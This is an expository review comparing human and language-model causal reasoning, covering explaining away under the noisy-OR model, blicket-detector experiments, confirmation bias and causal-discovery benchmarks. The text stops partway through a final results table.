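The closest study is *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether nine models and about 100 people per task see patterns that the evidence doesn't support. In the first of three tests, participants read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about members of another. In both communities, 69% of the statements described good behaviour, so the contingency between community and behaviour was zero. Participants then chose which community to take a teammate from. The second test was similar, with good and bad news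 about a large and a small company. In the third, participants read two stories about events that might be connected and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Rated connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.2 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models often have stronger illusions than people. The choices of a teammate are weak evidence for this, because a perfectly rational participant could choose the larger community every time. Someone who starts with no expectations about either community and applies Bayes' rule would estimate that the next action is good with probability 19/28 = 0.679 in the larger community and 10/15 = 0.667 in the smaller one, which makes the larger one a slightly better choice.

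Two control experiments are more informative, and indicate that GPT-5.2 used the proportions, but not consistently. In one, the larger community had a slightly worse record (67% good against 69%), so the same calculation narrowly favoured the smaller one, but GPT-5.2 chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. In the other, both communities had 13 statements and the records differed more (54% against 69%), but GPT-5.2 still chose the worse one 29% of the time.

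The stories come closer to the illusion of causality. In one of them, a surge in emails came before a decision about a promotion. GPT-5.2 rated the connections 6.2 on average, but only 2.6 when the supposed effects came first and 7.0 when there was direct evidence of a link. It could therefore tell weak evidence from strong, but it rated an ambiguous connection almost as highly as a documented one. A rating somewhat above 4 would be defensible, because the timing is some evidence of a link. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, though the average was still 11% higher than that of the human participants.

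## Judging which of several causes was at work

An online shop's website has become slow. The database may be overloaded, or last night's software update may be faulty, and each fault needs a different repair. An engineer who knows what both faults do can easily predict that either one will slow the site. But to choose a repair, they have to reason from the slow site back to the fault that caused it.

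Evidence about one fault then also affects belief in the other. If the engineer finds that the update is faulty, that accounts for the slowness and leaves less reason to suspect the database. Psychologists use the term "explaining away" for lowering belief in one possible cause of an observed effect after learning that another was present.

### The noisy-OR model

How far belief should fall depends on how the causes combine. The noisy-OR model assumes that each cause, if present, has its own separate chance of producing the effect, so one cause can be enough. A background rate stands for everything the model leaves out. For two causes the formula is

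P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

C1 and C2 are 1 when the cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths m1 and m2 are the chances that each cause produces the effect by itself, and b is the background rate. The formula multiplies the chances that each source fails to produce the effect, then subtracts the product from 1.

*Abstraction in Belief Networks* (Provan, 2013) describes a diagnostic network that uses this model for every causal influence. The model is attractive because it needs few numbers. An effect with ten possible causes takes ten strengths and a background rate, whereas a full table would need a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes.

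Suppose that each fault on the website has a prior probability of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8, and that the background rate is 0.1. The chance of a slow site is then:

- neither fault: 0.1
- one fault: 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82
- both faults: 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964

Bayes' rule turns these into beliefs about the database. If the site is slow and the update is fine, the probability that the database is overloaded is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89. If the update is faulty, it is 0.964/(0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54. (The priors cancel because they are all 0.5.)

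| What the engineer knows | Probability that the database is overloaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| Update faulty, speed of the site unknown | 0.50 |
| Site slow | 0.66 |
| Site slow, update fine | 0.89 |
| Site slow, update faulty | 0.54 |
| Site not slow | 0.17 |
| Somebody slowed the site on purpose | 0.50 |

The usual measure of explaining away is the difference between the fourth and fifth rows, here 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35. The second row also matters because the faults occur independently, so until the engineer knows whether the site is slow, finding one fault is no evidence about the other. Somebody who changes their estimate of the other fault's probability at this point commits a Markov violation.

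In the last row, a colleague has throttled the site to test how customers react. This is an intervention on the effect, so the slowness is not evidence for or against either fault, and belief in the database fault stays at 0.5 whatever the engineer learns about the update.

These beliefs affect which repairs are worth making. Suppose the update is faulty, and any fault left unrepaired could slow the site again the next day, independently of whether it did so today. Rolling back the update leaves a 0.54 × 0.82 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.49 chance of a slow site, while fixing only the database leaves a chance of 0.82. An engineer who explained away too little, and still put the probability of a database fault at 0.8, would expect a 0.68 chance of a slow site after the rollback. They might then pay for a second repair that was not worth its cost.

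All of this assumes that one fault is enough to slow the site down, which people tend to assume by default. If the site slowed down only when both faults were present, finding one would make the other more likely.

### What people do

The standard human comparison comes from *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2017). In the part of the study later reused for language models, 48 students at New York University read about two causes of one effect. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility in a society. The other stories were about the weather and the economy. Rehder and Waldmann chose subjects that students were unlikely to know much about. They also varied whether a cause raised or lowered the effect, so other students read that urbanization lowers mobility.

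The students first learned the causal links and took a test on them. They then answered 11 kinds of question with a slider from 0 to 100, while a diagram of the links stayed on the screen. Three questions asked how likely the effect was, given the causes. Two asked about one cause when the students knew only the state of the other. The remaining six asked about a cause when the effect was present or absent, with the other cause present, absent or unknown.

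The students correctly judged the effect more likely when more causes were present. Once the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, but this explaining away was only about 0.09 in their judgments. They also committed Markov violations. When they knew nothing about the effect, they judged one cause more likely if the other was present, which Rehder and Waldmann call the rich-get-richer principle.

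One psychological model of these errors assumes that people imagine possible states of the world and judge how likely something is by how often it occurs in them. They start from a state with everything present or everything absent, and change one thing at each step. Someone who stops after a few steps has mostly imagined states in which the two causes are both present or both absent, so the causes seem correlated. With enough steps, the error disappears. The version of the model that best fitted the students' answers averaged only 3.7 steps.

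### From four models to more than twenty

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the same questions. Each prompt contained the whole story and one question, which the model had to answer with a number. The table compares the average patterns. The last column shows how closely each model's answers matched the students' in rank order, where 1 is perfect agreement.

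| | Treats the causes as independent | Lowers belief when the other cause is present | Raises belief when the other cause is absent | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | Weakly | Yes | |
| GPT-3.5 | No | No, raises it | Barely | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Weakly | Strongly | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | No, raises it | Strongly | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Barely | 0.76 |

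The third and fourth columns compare each answer with the model's belief when it knew only that the effect had occurred. In the website example, that belief is 0.66, which lies between 0.54 and 0.89. It must always lie between the other two values because it is their weighted average. Claude 3 Opus raised its estimate both when the other cause was present and when it was absent, and no single set of probabilities allows that. This check is useful because it can be done without knowing the correct answer.

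Three of the four models avoided the students' error about independent causes. When Dettki and colleagues fitted the psychological model of imagined states to the language models, they estimated between 26 and 44 steps, and the psychological model improved on an ordinary causal calculation only for GPT-3.5. Language models that avoid one human error can still make others, such as the illusion of causality that Gemini 1.5 Pro showed when Carro and colleagues asked it to rate useless treatments.

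These early results were also unstable. In a preprint of the same study, Dettki and colleagues had reported that Gemini-Pro violated independence and failed to explain away, while Claude 3 Opus did explain away. The example prompt in the preprint gave a reason for each causal link and contrasted high urbanization with low, while the one in the later version contrasted high with normal. These differences may explain the change in results, though the version of Gemini may also have changed.

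Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, extended the test to more than 20 models and varied the prompts in three ways. They replaced the names of the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". They inserted irrelevant text, either filler in mock Latin or a sentence from one of the other stories. They also asked for a number either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. Combining these variations gave eight versions of the test.

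Most models explained away more than the students did and treated the causes as independent. With the original stories, 27 of 30 models and settings explained away at least a little, and 24 did so more than people did (Dettki 2025, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*). Eight committed Markov violations when they had to answer immediately. The failures were concentrated among the older and smaller models. All of the models are more than a year old, and the newest listed in Dettki's 2025 master's thesis on the same experiments, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

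Step-by-step reasoning mainly helped the weaker models. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and the students' rose from 0.34 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at about 0.85 without it, and no model got much higher. But the reasoning also made GPT-4o and o3-mini explain away slightly less, and it worsened Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations.

Random names made little difference for most models, which is evidence that they used the links in the prompt and not remembered facts about cities and religion. Irrelevant text had a larger effect, making the models' answers less consistent and their Markov violations more frequent, although step-by-step reasoning undid much of this. The violations were still smaller than the students', but that comparison favours people, because the students did not have to read the irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern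 of answers in all eight versions.

### Is weak explaining away a mistake?

Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong, because the stories don't include how common the causes are or how strongly they act. Dettki and colleagues therefore looked for the causal strengths, background rate and prior that best reproduced each language model's answers. They also fitted these values to the answers to ten of the questions and used them to predict the answer to the eleventh. If the prediction is good, the answers could all come from a single noisy-OR model.

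By this standard, the students were about as consistent as the typical language model, and the best models were more consistent than the students. But consistency alone proves little, and the fitted values are more informative. A language model that answered 50 to every question would match a noisy-OR model exactly, with causes of zero strength and a background rate of 0.5.

Models that explained away strongly and respected independence had background rates of 0 to 0.1 and strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. They answered as if the two causes in the story were almost the only ones and nearly always produced the effect. Models with weak explaining away or Markov violations had background rates of 0.15 to 0.62 and strengths of 0.25 to 0.82. The students also seemed to allow for causes outside the story more than most models did.

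Weak explaining away can be reasonable. With a background rate of 0.4 and causal strengths of 0.6, the correct amount is only 0.11, close to what the students showed. If a slow website often has some third cause, finding that the update is fine only slightly raises the probability that the database is at fault.

But the students' answers suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the 2025 study of four models, Dettki and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula to each student. On average, the fitted chance of the effect was about 23% with neither cause, 71% with one and 95% with both. Someone who held those beliefs should explain away by about 0.18, twice the amount observed.

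The slider may account for some of the rest. It started at 50, which could have kept the students' answers near the middle. Their average answers spanned 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o. Stretching their answers to GPT-4o's range would raise their explaining away from 0.09 to about 0.13 and would also make their Markov violations larger.

Those violations are harder to defend, because no background rate for the effect can make independent causes look related. A student might have suspected that the two causes tend to occur together. The models' prompts included the statement that each cause can bring about the effect independently, but this describes how the causes act and does not strictly rule out a correlation between them. Real knowledge about cities and religion should mostly cancel out, because the direction of the links varied between students, but a general feeling that things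 go together would not cancel out.

Such a feeling would produce both human errors. In the website example, with strengths of 0.8 and a background rate of 0.1, if the engineer thinks the database has a 60% chance of being overloaded when the update is faulty and a 40% chance when the update is fine, explaining away falls from 0.35 to 0.21. Whether this belief is a mistake depends on whether faults really do occur together, as they might if a rushed team neglects both the database and its updates.

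Following the stated rule closely can also cause errors. A model that treats the two faults as the only possible causes will assign a probability of 1 to the database being overloaded, given that the site is slow and the update is fine. If the background rate is really 0.3, the correct probability is 0.74, and about one time in four the engineer will repair a database that was working normally. Dettki likewise points out that low background rates and strong causes are not the best assumptions for every task.

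The prompts did not tell the models whether to consider unmentioned causes, so people and models may differ partly because they interpreted an ambiguous question differently. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "there are no other causes" or "other causes are common", and checking whether the fitted background rate changes. A model that adjusted its answers to such statements would be more useful for diagnosis than one that always ignored unmentioned causes, or one that always allowed for them as the students did.

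### The middle of a chain

In one other comparison, language models did share a human bias. *Chain versus common cause* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024) asked people and three models to judge how strongly one event, C, causes another, B. C was the middle of a chain (A→C→B) in some cases and a common cause (A←C→B) in others.

The judgments should be the same if the link from C to B is the same, because in both structures, once we know whether C occurred, knowing about A doesn't help us predict B. Suppose an overloaded database slows the website 80% of the time. That figure does not change if we learn that a sales promotion caused the overload, or that the overload also delays the company's accounts.

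People nevertheless judged C to be a stronger cause of B in the chain than in the common-cause structure or when they saw the link alone. They may think of the middle event as the mechanism through which the first one works, and so overrate its effect. An engineer with this bias would overestimate the benefit of fixing the database after a promotion.

The three models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, showed a similar bias when Keshmirian and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The bias did not depend on the particular events in the question, which suggests that the models were responding to the causal structure rather than to familiar examples. Dettki and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so some of the models in their studies might look more human at the higher settings that people often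 use.

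## Finding by trial which causes are needed and how they combine

The engineer with the slow website knew that either fault alone was enough to slow the site, but people often don't know in advance how causes combine. A page might fail to load only for visitors who have both an old browser and a certain extension. An engineer who tests the two separately will conclude that neither matters. The engineer has to try combinations, and some reveal much more than others.

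### The blicket detector

Psychologists study this problem with a machine called a blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 for experiments with young children. The machine lights up when somebody puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets look no different from the other objects, so a learner can identify them only by trying them. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket turns the machine on, while a conjunctive rule requires all the blickets at once.

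The causal graph is the same under both rules, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine. Only the equation for the machine differs, so a learner has to work out both which objects matter and how they combine.

### Choosing an informative test

Suppose there are four objects, A, B, C and D. Two of them are blickets, and the rule is unknown. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 hypotheses. If all 12 are equally likely, the information gain from a test is

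log2(number of hypotheses before the test / number left after it)

A test that rules out half the hypotheses gives one bit of information. The learner doesn't know the result in advance, so they have to average the information gained over the possible results.

If the learner tests A alone, the light comes on under the three disjunctive hypotheses that include A and under none of the conjunctive ones. The learner therefore has a 3 in 12 chance of gaining log2(12/3) = 2 bits, and a 9 in 12 chance of gaining log2(12/9) = 0.42 bits. The expected gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42 = 0.81 bits.

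If the learner tests A and B together, the light comes on under five disjunctive hypotheses (all except the one in which C and D are the causes) and one conjunctive hypothesis. Six hypotheses remain whether or not the light comes on, so the test gives exactly 1 bit of information.

| Objects on the machine | Disjunctive hypotheses that predict light | Conjunctive hypotheses that predict light | Expected gain (bits) |
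|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.81 |
| Two | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Three | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.81 |
| Four | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |

Separating 12 hypotheses takes log2(12) = 3.6 bits, so no plan can guarantee an answer in fewer than four tests. Picking the most informative test each time never takes more than four. For example, if the machine needs both A and C:

1. A and B: the light stays off, and six hypotheses remain.
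2. A, B and C: the light comes on, and three remain.
3. C alone: the light stays off, and two remain.
4. A and C: the light comes on, which leaves only the correct answer.

A more natural plan is to test the objects one at a time. This works very well for a disjunctive rule, which takes two or three tests. Under a conjunctive rule, A, B and C each do nothing alone, so all six conjunctive hypotheses are still possible after three tests. Testing the pairs can then take another five.

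Conjunctive rules are not inherently harder than disjunctive ones. Someone who starts with all four objects on the machine and leaves out a different one each time will solve a conjunctive rule in two or three tests, because the light goes out whenever the missing object is a blicket. The same plan can take eight tests for a disjunctive rule.

Learners in the experiments below usually did not know how many objects were blickets. With four objects, there are 32 hypotheses, since any of the 16 possible sets could be the blickets under either rule. Testing two objects together is still the best first step, and no plan can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests.

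### Four-year-olds and adults

Adults tend to assume that one cause is enough, even after seeing evidence that it isn't. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) showed this in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, in which people watched an experimenter test objects on a machine. In the conjunctive version, objects A, B and C each failed to switch the machine on alone. A with B and B with C also failed, and only A with C worked. The experimenter then repeated the demonstration with three other objects.

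The next trials used three new objects, D, E and F, on the same machine. The machine stayed off all three times D was placed on it alone, and the one time E was. It then came on for D and F together, for all three objects, and for D and F again. Nobody saw F alone. If one blicket is enough to turn on the machine, F is a blicket and D is not. If the machine needs two, D must be a blicket as well.

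After the conjunctive demonstration, 92% of 25 young children, most of them four or five years old, called D a blicket, but only 25% of 28 adults did. Adults might have been reluctant to call an object a blicket if it does nothing by itself, so the experimenter also asked which objects to use to switch the machine on. Twenty-one of the 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of the 28 adults chose just one.

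In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) gave the same task to the ages in between. The share who called D a blicket was 56% at ages 6 to 7, 60% at 9 to 11 and 28% at 12 to 14. One explanation is that people meet more disjunctive causes as they grow up and come to expect them. Another is that older people search more narrowly and consider fewer unusual hypotheses. In a similar task about people's behaviour, adolescents expected personality to explain what people did, but they changed their minds more readily than adults when the evidence pointed to the situation. This suggests that experience does not fully explain the age differences.

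Whether the adults are making a mistake depends on what they assume about the machine. If it always works the same way, the demonstration rules out a disjunctive rule. Even if blickets worked only 90% of the time, what the participants saw would be more than 2,000 times as likely under a conjunctive rule as under a disjunctive one. An adult could defend the disjunctive answer by assuming that the machine is very unreliable, or that the new objects work differently from the old ones. The second assumption is not absurd, but the children evidently didn't make it.

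### Adults who run their own tests

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether adults do better when they choose the tests. They recruited 306 adults and gave them four objects, two of which were active. A third of the participants ran their own tests for as long as they liked. Another third each watched the tests and results of one of these people. The rest proposed tests but received the results of somebody else's. Half of each group had a conjunctive machine, with these results:

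| | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ran their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, saw other results | 12% | 57% |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that adults' earlier failures came from having to watch. The comparison between the people who ran tests and those who watched supports this to some extent, because both groups had the same evidence. But 69% of the watchers chose the conjunctive rule, whereas only a quarter of the adults in the earlier experiment treated D as a blicket. Watching therefore can't explain most of the difference between the two studies. A likelier reason is that Samiei and colleagues described both rules and asked participants to pick one, so nobody had to think of the conjunctive rule unprompted. (Guessing would have given 50%.)

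The result for the proposers is hard to interpret. Samiei and colleagues think people need to see the outcome of the tests they choose. But proposers who mistook the result they were shown for that of their own test would have been learning from false evidence, which could also explain why they did badly.

Many of the adults who failed seem to have stopped testing too early. Adults made 9.6 tests on average with the conjunctive machine, and those who got both the objects and the rule right averaged 11.2. If both averages are correct, those who failed averaged only about six.

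### Language models as testers

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step, the model puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and reads whether the light is on. After at most 32 steps, it has to say whether each object is a blicket. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when both blickets were needed to turn on the light (a conjunctive rule) than when either was enough (a disjunctive rule).

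For comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the expected information gain of every possible next move and makes the best one. With eight objects there are 512 hypotheses, and the program always narrowed them down to one. It needed slightly fewer steps for conjunctive rules (12.7 on average) than for disjunctive ones (14.6), so the models' difficulty with conjunctive rules does not come from a lack of available information. The published scores imply the following average numbers of hypotheses left at the end:

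| | Disjunctive | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Program that maximises information gain | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |

Random moves had an advantage here because the program that made them always used all 32 steps, while the models could stop early. But random moves also left more hypotheses remaining under the conjunctive rule, so this rule is harder for someone who tests without a plan. The game starts with most of the objects off the machine, which favours testing them one at a time.

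Poor tests explained only some of the models' errors. GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the complete record of the ideal program's tests, which is enough to determine the answer. This improved their answers on conjunctive rules, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse on conjunctive rules than on disjunctive ones.

Two of the published transcripts illustrate the errors. In one, GPT-4o wrote that one object had switched the machine on by itself, which it had not, and concluded that one blicket was enough. In the other, the light came on when object 7 joined six other objects and went out when object 7 was removed. DeepSeek-R1 decided that object 7 was the only blicket, but the machine also needed object 5. Trying object 7 alone would have exposed the mistake.

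More reasoning did not necessarily help. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, ruled out conjunctive hypotheses more slowly at higher reasoning settings.

When GX-Chen and colleagues gave models a text version of the demonstration by Lucas and colleagues, most favoured the disjunctive rule even after conjunctive evidence, as adults do. They suspect that models picked up this bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this. Testing objects one at a time could also produce part of this pattern, but it can't explain the wrong conclusions that models drew from the ideal program's record.

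### How the newer models compare with people

Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same four-object task as their human participants. The table shows how often each got both the objects and the rule right, and how many tests successful runs took when the rule was conjunctive.

| | Conjunctive | Disjunctive | Tests in successful conjunctive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
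| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

The fair comparison for GPT-5 on conjunctive rules is with all the adults who ran their own tests, and GPT-5 did better than they did. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below "top human performance" on these rules, but they define the top humans as participants who got everything right, so this group scored 100% by definition. GPT-5's runs would also score 100% if we selected them in the same way.

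The size of GPT-5's lead is uncertain because the 24 runs cover only six different pairs of active objects, with four runs for each, so they provide less independent evidence than 24 different problems would. GPT-5 was also not clearly more efficient than people. When it succeeded, it used about as many tests as successful adults did, and both used roughly twice the minimum that a perfect planner would need to be sure of the answer.

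In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, a 2026 study by Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard conjunctive and disjunctive problem, with up to five objects. Some of the improvement over earlier models may come from the prompt, which named the two possible rules, whereas the prompts of GX-Chen and colleagues mentioned only "some hidden rule". Still, the results for GPT-5 and Claude suggest that a strong disjunctive bias is a weakness of particular models and prompts rather than of language models in general.

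### Tests that can only confirm

A learner can also lose time by trying only what they expect to work. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and then proposed triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules. Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement, although 21 found it eventually. This preference for tests expected to support one's guess is called confirmation bias.

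Testing examples that fit a guess can be useful, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. If the guess is too broad, some examples that fit it will fail, so trying them is a good way to find the error. But everything that fits a guess that is too narrow also fits the true rule, so only examples outside the guess can refute it.

The disjunctive bias is a case of guessing too broadly. With four objects, the rule "either A or B is enough" predicts light for 12 of the 16 possible combinations, while "both A and B are needed" predicts light for only four of those 12. If one of these rules is correct, testing A alone will refute the other. A learner who believes the disjunctive rule expects this test to produce light, and one who believes the conjunctive rule expects it not to. The test can distinguish the rules because they predict different results,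 whether or not the learner expects it to work.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave Wason's task to 11 models, counting some twice because they were tested with and without reasoning. Models that tried more triples that didn't fit their current guess tended to find the rule more often. But Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% with reasoning switched on, even though it tried far fewer such triples.

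Jhaveri and colleagues then gave the models two instructions that help people. The first was to pick a property of the last triple and try its opposite. The second was to look for two complementary rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Together, the instructions raised the reasoning models' average success rate from 42% to 56%. For models without reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and fell to 13% with the second.

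The instruction to try opposites also helped reasoning models on a version of the blicket detector, raising their average success rate from 52% to 62%. Most of the gain came from Qwen3-32B, which rose from 57% to 86%. Without reasoning, the same model dropped from 64% to 56%.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) is a similar test with words. In each of its 100 games, a model sees three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, and has to discover that the hidden rule is a broader one, such as animals. GPT-5.2-Chat succeeded in 75% of games, and the best model without reasoning in 41%. GPT-5.2-Chat expected about 27% of its tests to fit its guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the 12 models, those with a higher share of such tests tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.78).

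That result is partly due to the design of the games. The first guess is usually too narrow in these games, so a model has to try cases that its guess rules out to make progress. An agent that learned from them to always try what it expects to fail would do badly when its guess was too broad. It would do better to write down at least two hypotheses and pick a test for which they predict different results.

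### Keeping several hypotheses in view

GX-Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o do this explicitly. The model first writes several hypotheses as short computer programs, each predicting whether the light will turn on given the objects on the machine. An ordinary program checks them against all the results so far and deletes those that got any result wrong. The model then receives the remaining hypotheses and chooses an action to disprove some of them. The cycle repeats, and the model writes new hypotheses if none are left.

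When the model started with enough different hypotheses, it tested more efficiently and answered more accurately, and the gap between conjunctive and disjunctive rules disappeared. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this to giving every listed hypothesis equal weight, so that the conjunctive ones are not neglected. However, the prompt for writing hypotheses also limited the model to rules that need one blicket or all of them. The ordinary agents never got this information, which may account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because performance improved with the number of hypotheses.

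Without such a procedure, an agent may run many tests without stating what it has learned. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that followed a plan spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. It may have revised them implicitly, but then nobody can check which result changed which belief. The paper proposes a protocol in which the agent moves from a hypothesis to a test, then to the evidence and a recorded change in belief. *EvoSCM* (2026) has the language model maintain several competing structural causal models. The language model picks the intervention that best separates them, commits to a prediction from each, and repairs the causal models whose predictions fail. One of the agents compared in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) also keeps rival explanations and screens each proposed test by which explanations it could refute.

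A list of hypotheses helps only if it contains the right one. Alderete and colleagues, at the company Amigo AI, tested what happens when the rule changes without warning. The machine first needs A and B, then switches to needing C, D and E after a set number of successes. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own with two assisted versions. One had a checklist of stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify. The other had the same checklist and a monitor, a second model that checked whether the rule had stopped working and, if so, prompted the agent to investigate.

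| | Correct overall | Stopped just as the rule changed | Correct if it kept testing after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 70% | 14% | 73% |
| Checklist | 68% | 28% | 94% |
| Checklist and monitor | 90% | 6% | 95% |

(The first column also includes runs that ended before the rule changed, all of which were correct.)

The checklist made Claude much better at finding the new rule, but it did not improve the overall result. Claude reached the point where the rule changed in more runs, and in many of those it stopped there and gave the old answer. It had no evidence of a change yet, so the mistake was more bad luck than bad reasoning. The monitor mostly prevented these mistakes. Alderete and colleagues began separating these runs only after noticing the problem in an earlier experiment, though they then applied the same definition throughout.

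In all eight unassisted runs where Claude kept testing but still answered wrong, it named all five objects as blickets. It had noticed that the rule was different but had not worked out which objects were unnecessary. Starting with all five on the machine and leaving out one at a time would have settled this in at most five tests.

The monitor also had an advantage because its designers knew that rules might change and wrote an instruction for that case. Two other conditions with tailored instructions showed no reliable improvement. When the order of the objects mattered, Claude succeeded in 20% of runs alone and 30% with full assistance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. The monitor often identified the machine as unreliable, but the agent had no procedure for deciding how many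 times to repeat a test.

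## Designing experiments under a budget

The agent with the unreliable blicket machine had no way of deciding how often to repeat a test. Most real experiments have the same problem, because results vary by chance and every test takes time or money. Anyone investigating a system with many variables has to choose which one to test, what to hold fixed, how many samples to collect, and when to stop.

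*Causal Discovery Bench*, published in November 2026, covers all four decisions in 6,727 runs with 13 language models. In each run, an agent receives a budget and a list of variables with meaningless names. It can spend the budget on observations of the system as it is or on experiments, which use more of it. An experiment sets one or more variables to one value in half the sample and to another in the other half. The agent must then name the direct causes of one outcome and estimate the direct effect of each. In 3,802 runs the system was linear, so each extra unit of a cause had the same average effect. No variable is hidden, which makes the task easier than most real investigations.

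### Which variable to test

A good plan usually starts with cheap observations to narrow the list of candidate causes, then tests the remaining candidates with experiments. The researchers calculated the cost of making ten observations per variable and running one experiment on each candidate that still looked like a direct cause. By default, they gave the agents five times that amount. With the default budget, a scripted statistical program found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. With a fifth of that budget, it did so in only 79, so a tight budget makes the task hard even for a competent investigator.

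The agents often left candidates untested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers studied most closely, left an average of 4.6 candidates unsettled in systems with 6 variables and 8.5 in systems with 18. Among the candidates it settled, it found slightly under half of the direct causes in both cases. Larger systems therefore mainly reduced how much of the problem it examined.

Choosing experiments well is also difficult when the goal is to repair a system. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and the agent could run 15 experiments. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses helped little. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached each stage, for some of the models.

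| | Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | Also moved it in the helpful direction | Ran a combination of settings that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 |

The two GPT-6 models almost always found a relevant control but then got the dose wrong or missed a second control that the repair also needed. Many of the other models never tried a relevant control by itself. Agents that ran a working combination recommended it 95% of the time, so the difficulty was finding one.

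A very simple script repaired about half of the systems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which repaired 53%. The script measured everything once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested them. Correlation can be useful for choosing what to test first, even though it is a poor guide to causes. Neither the script nor any agent could reliably repair systems with two independent faults.

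### Recovering a whole graph

The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb and colleagues, September 2026) sets a different task, in which an agent must draw every arrow in a graph of four to seven variables. The agent receives 15 to 50 observations and can intervene on one variable at a time, with a budget close to the smallest number of interventions that could determine every arrow's direction.

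The main score combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the agent found. (It is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over graphs.)

| | Score (%) | Submitted arrows that were right (%) | True arrows found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm with interventions | 42.7 | 66.9 | 32.8 |
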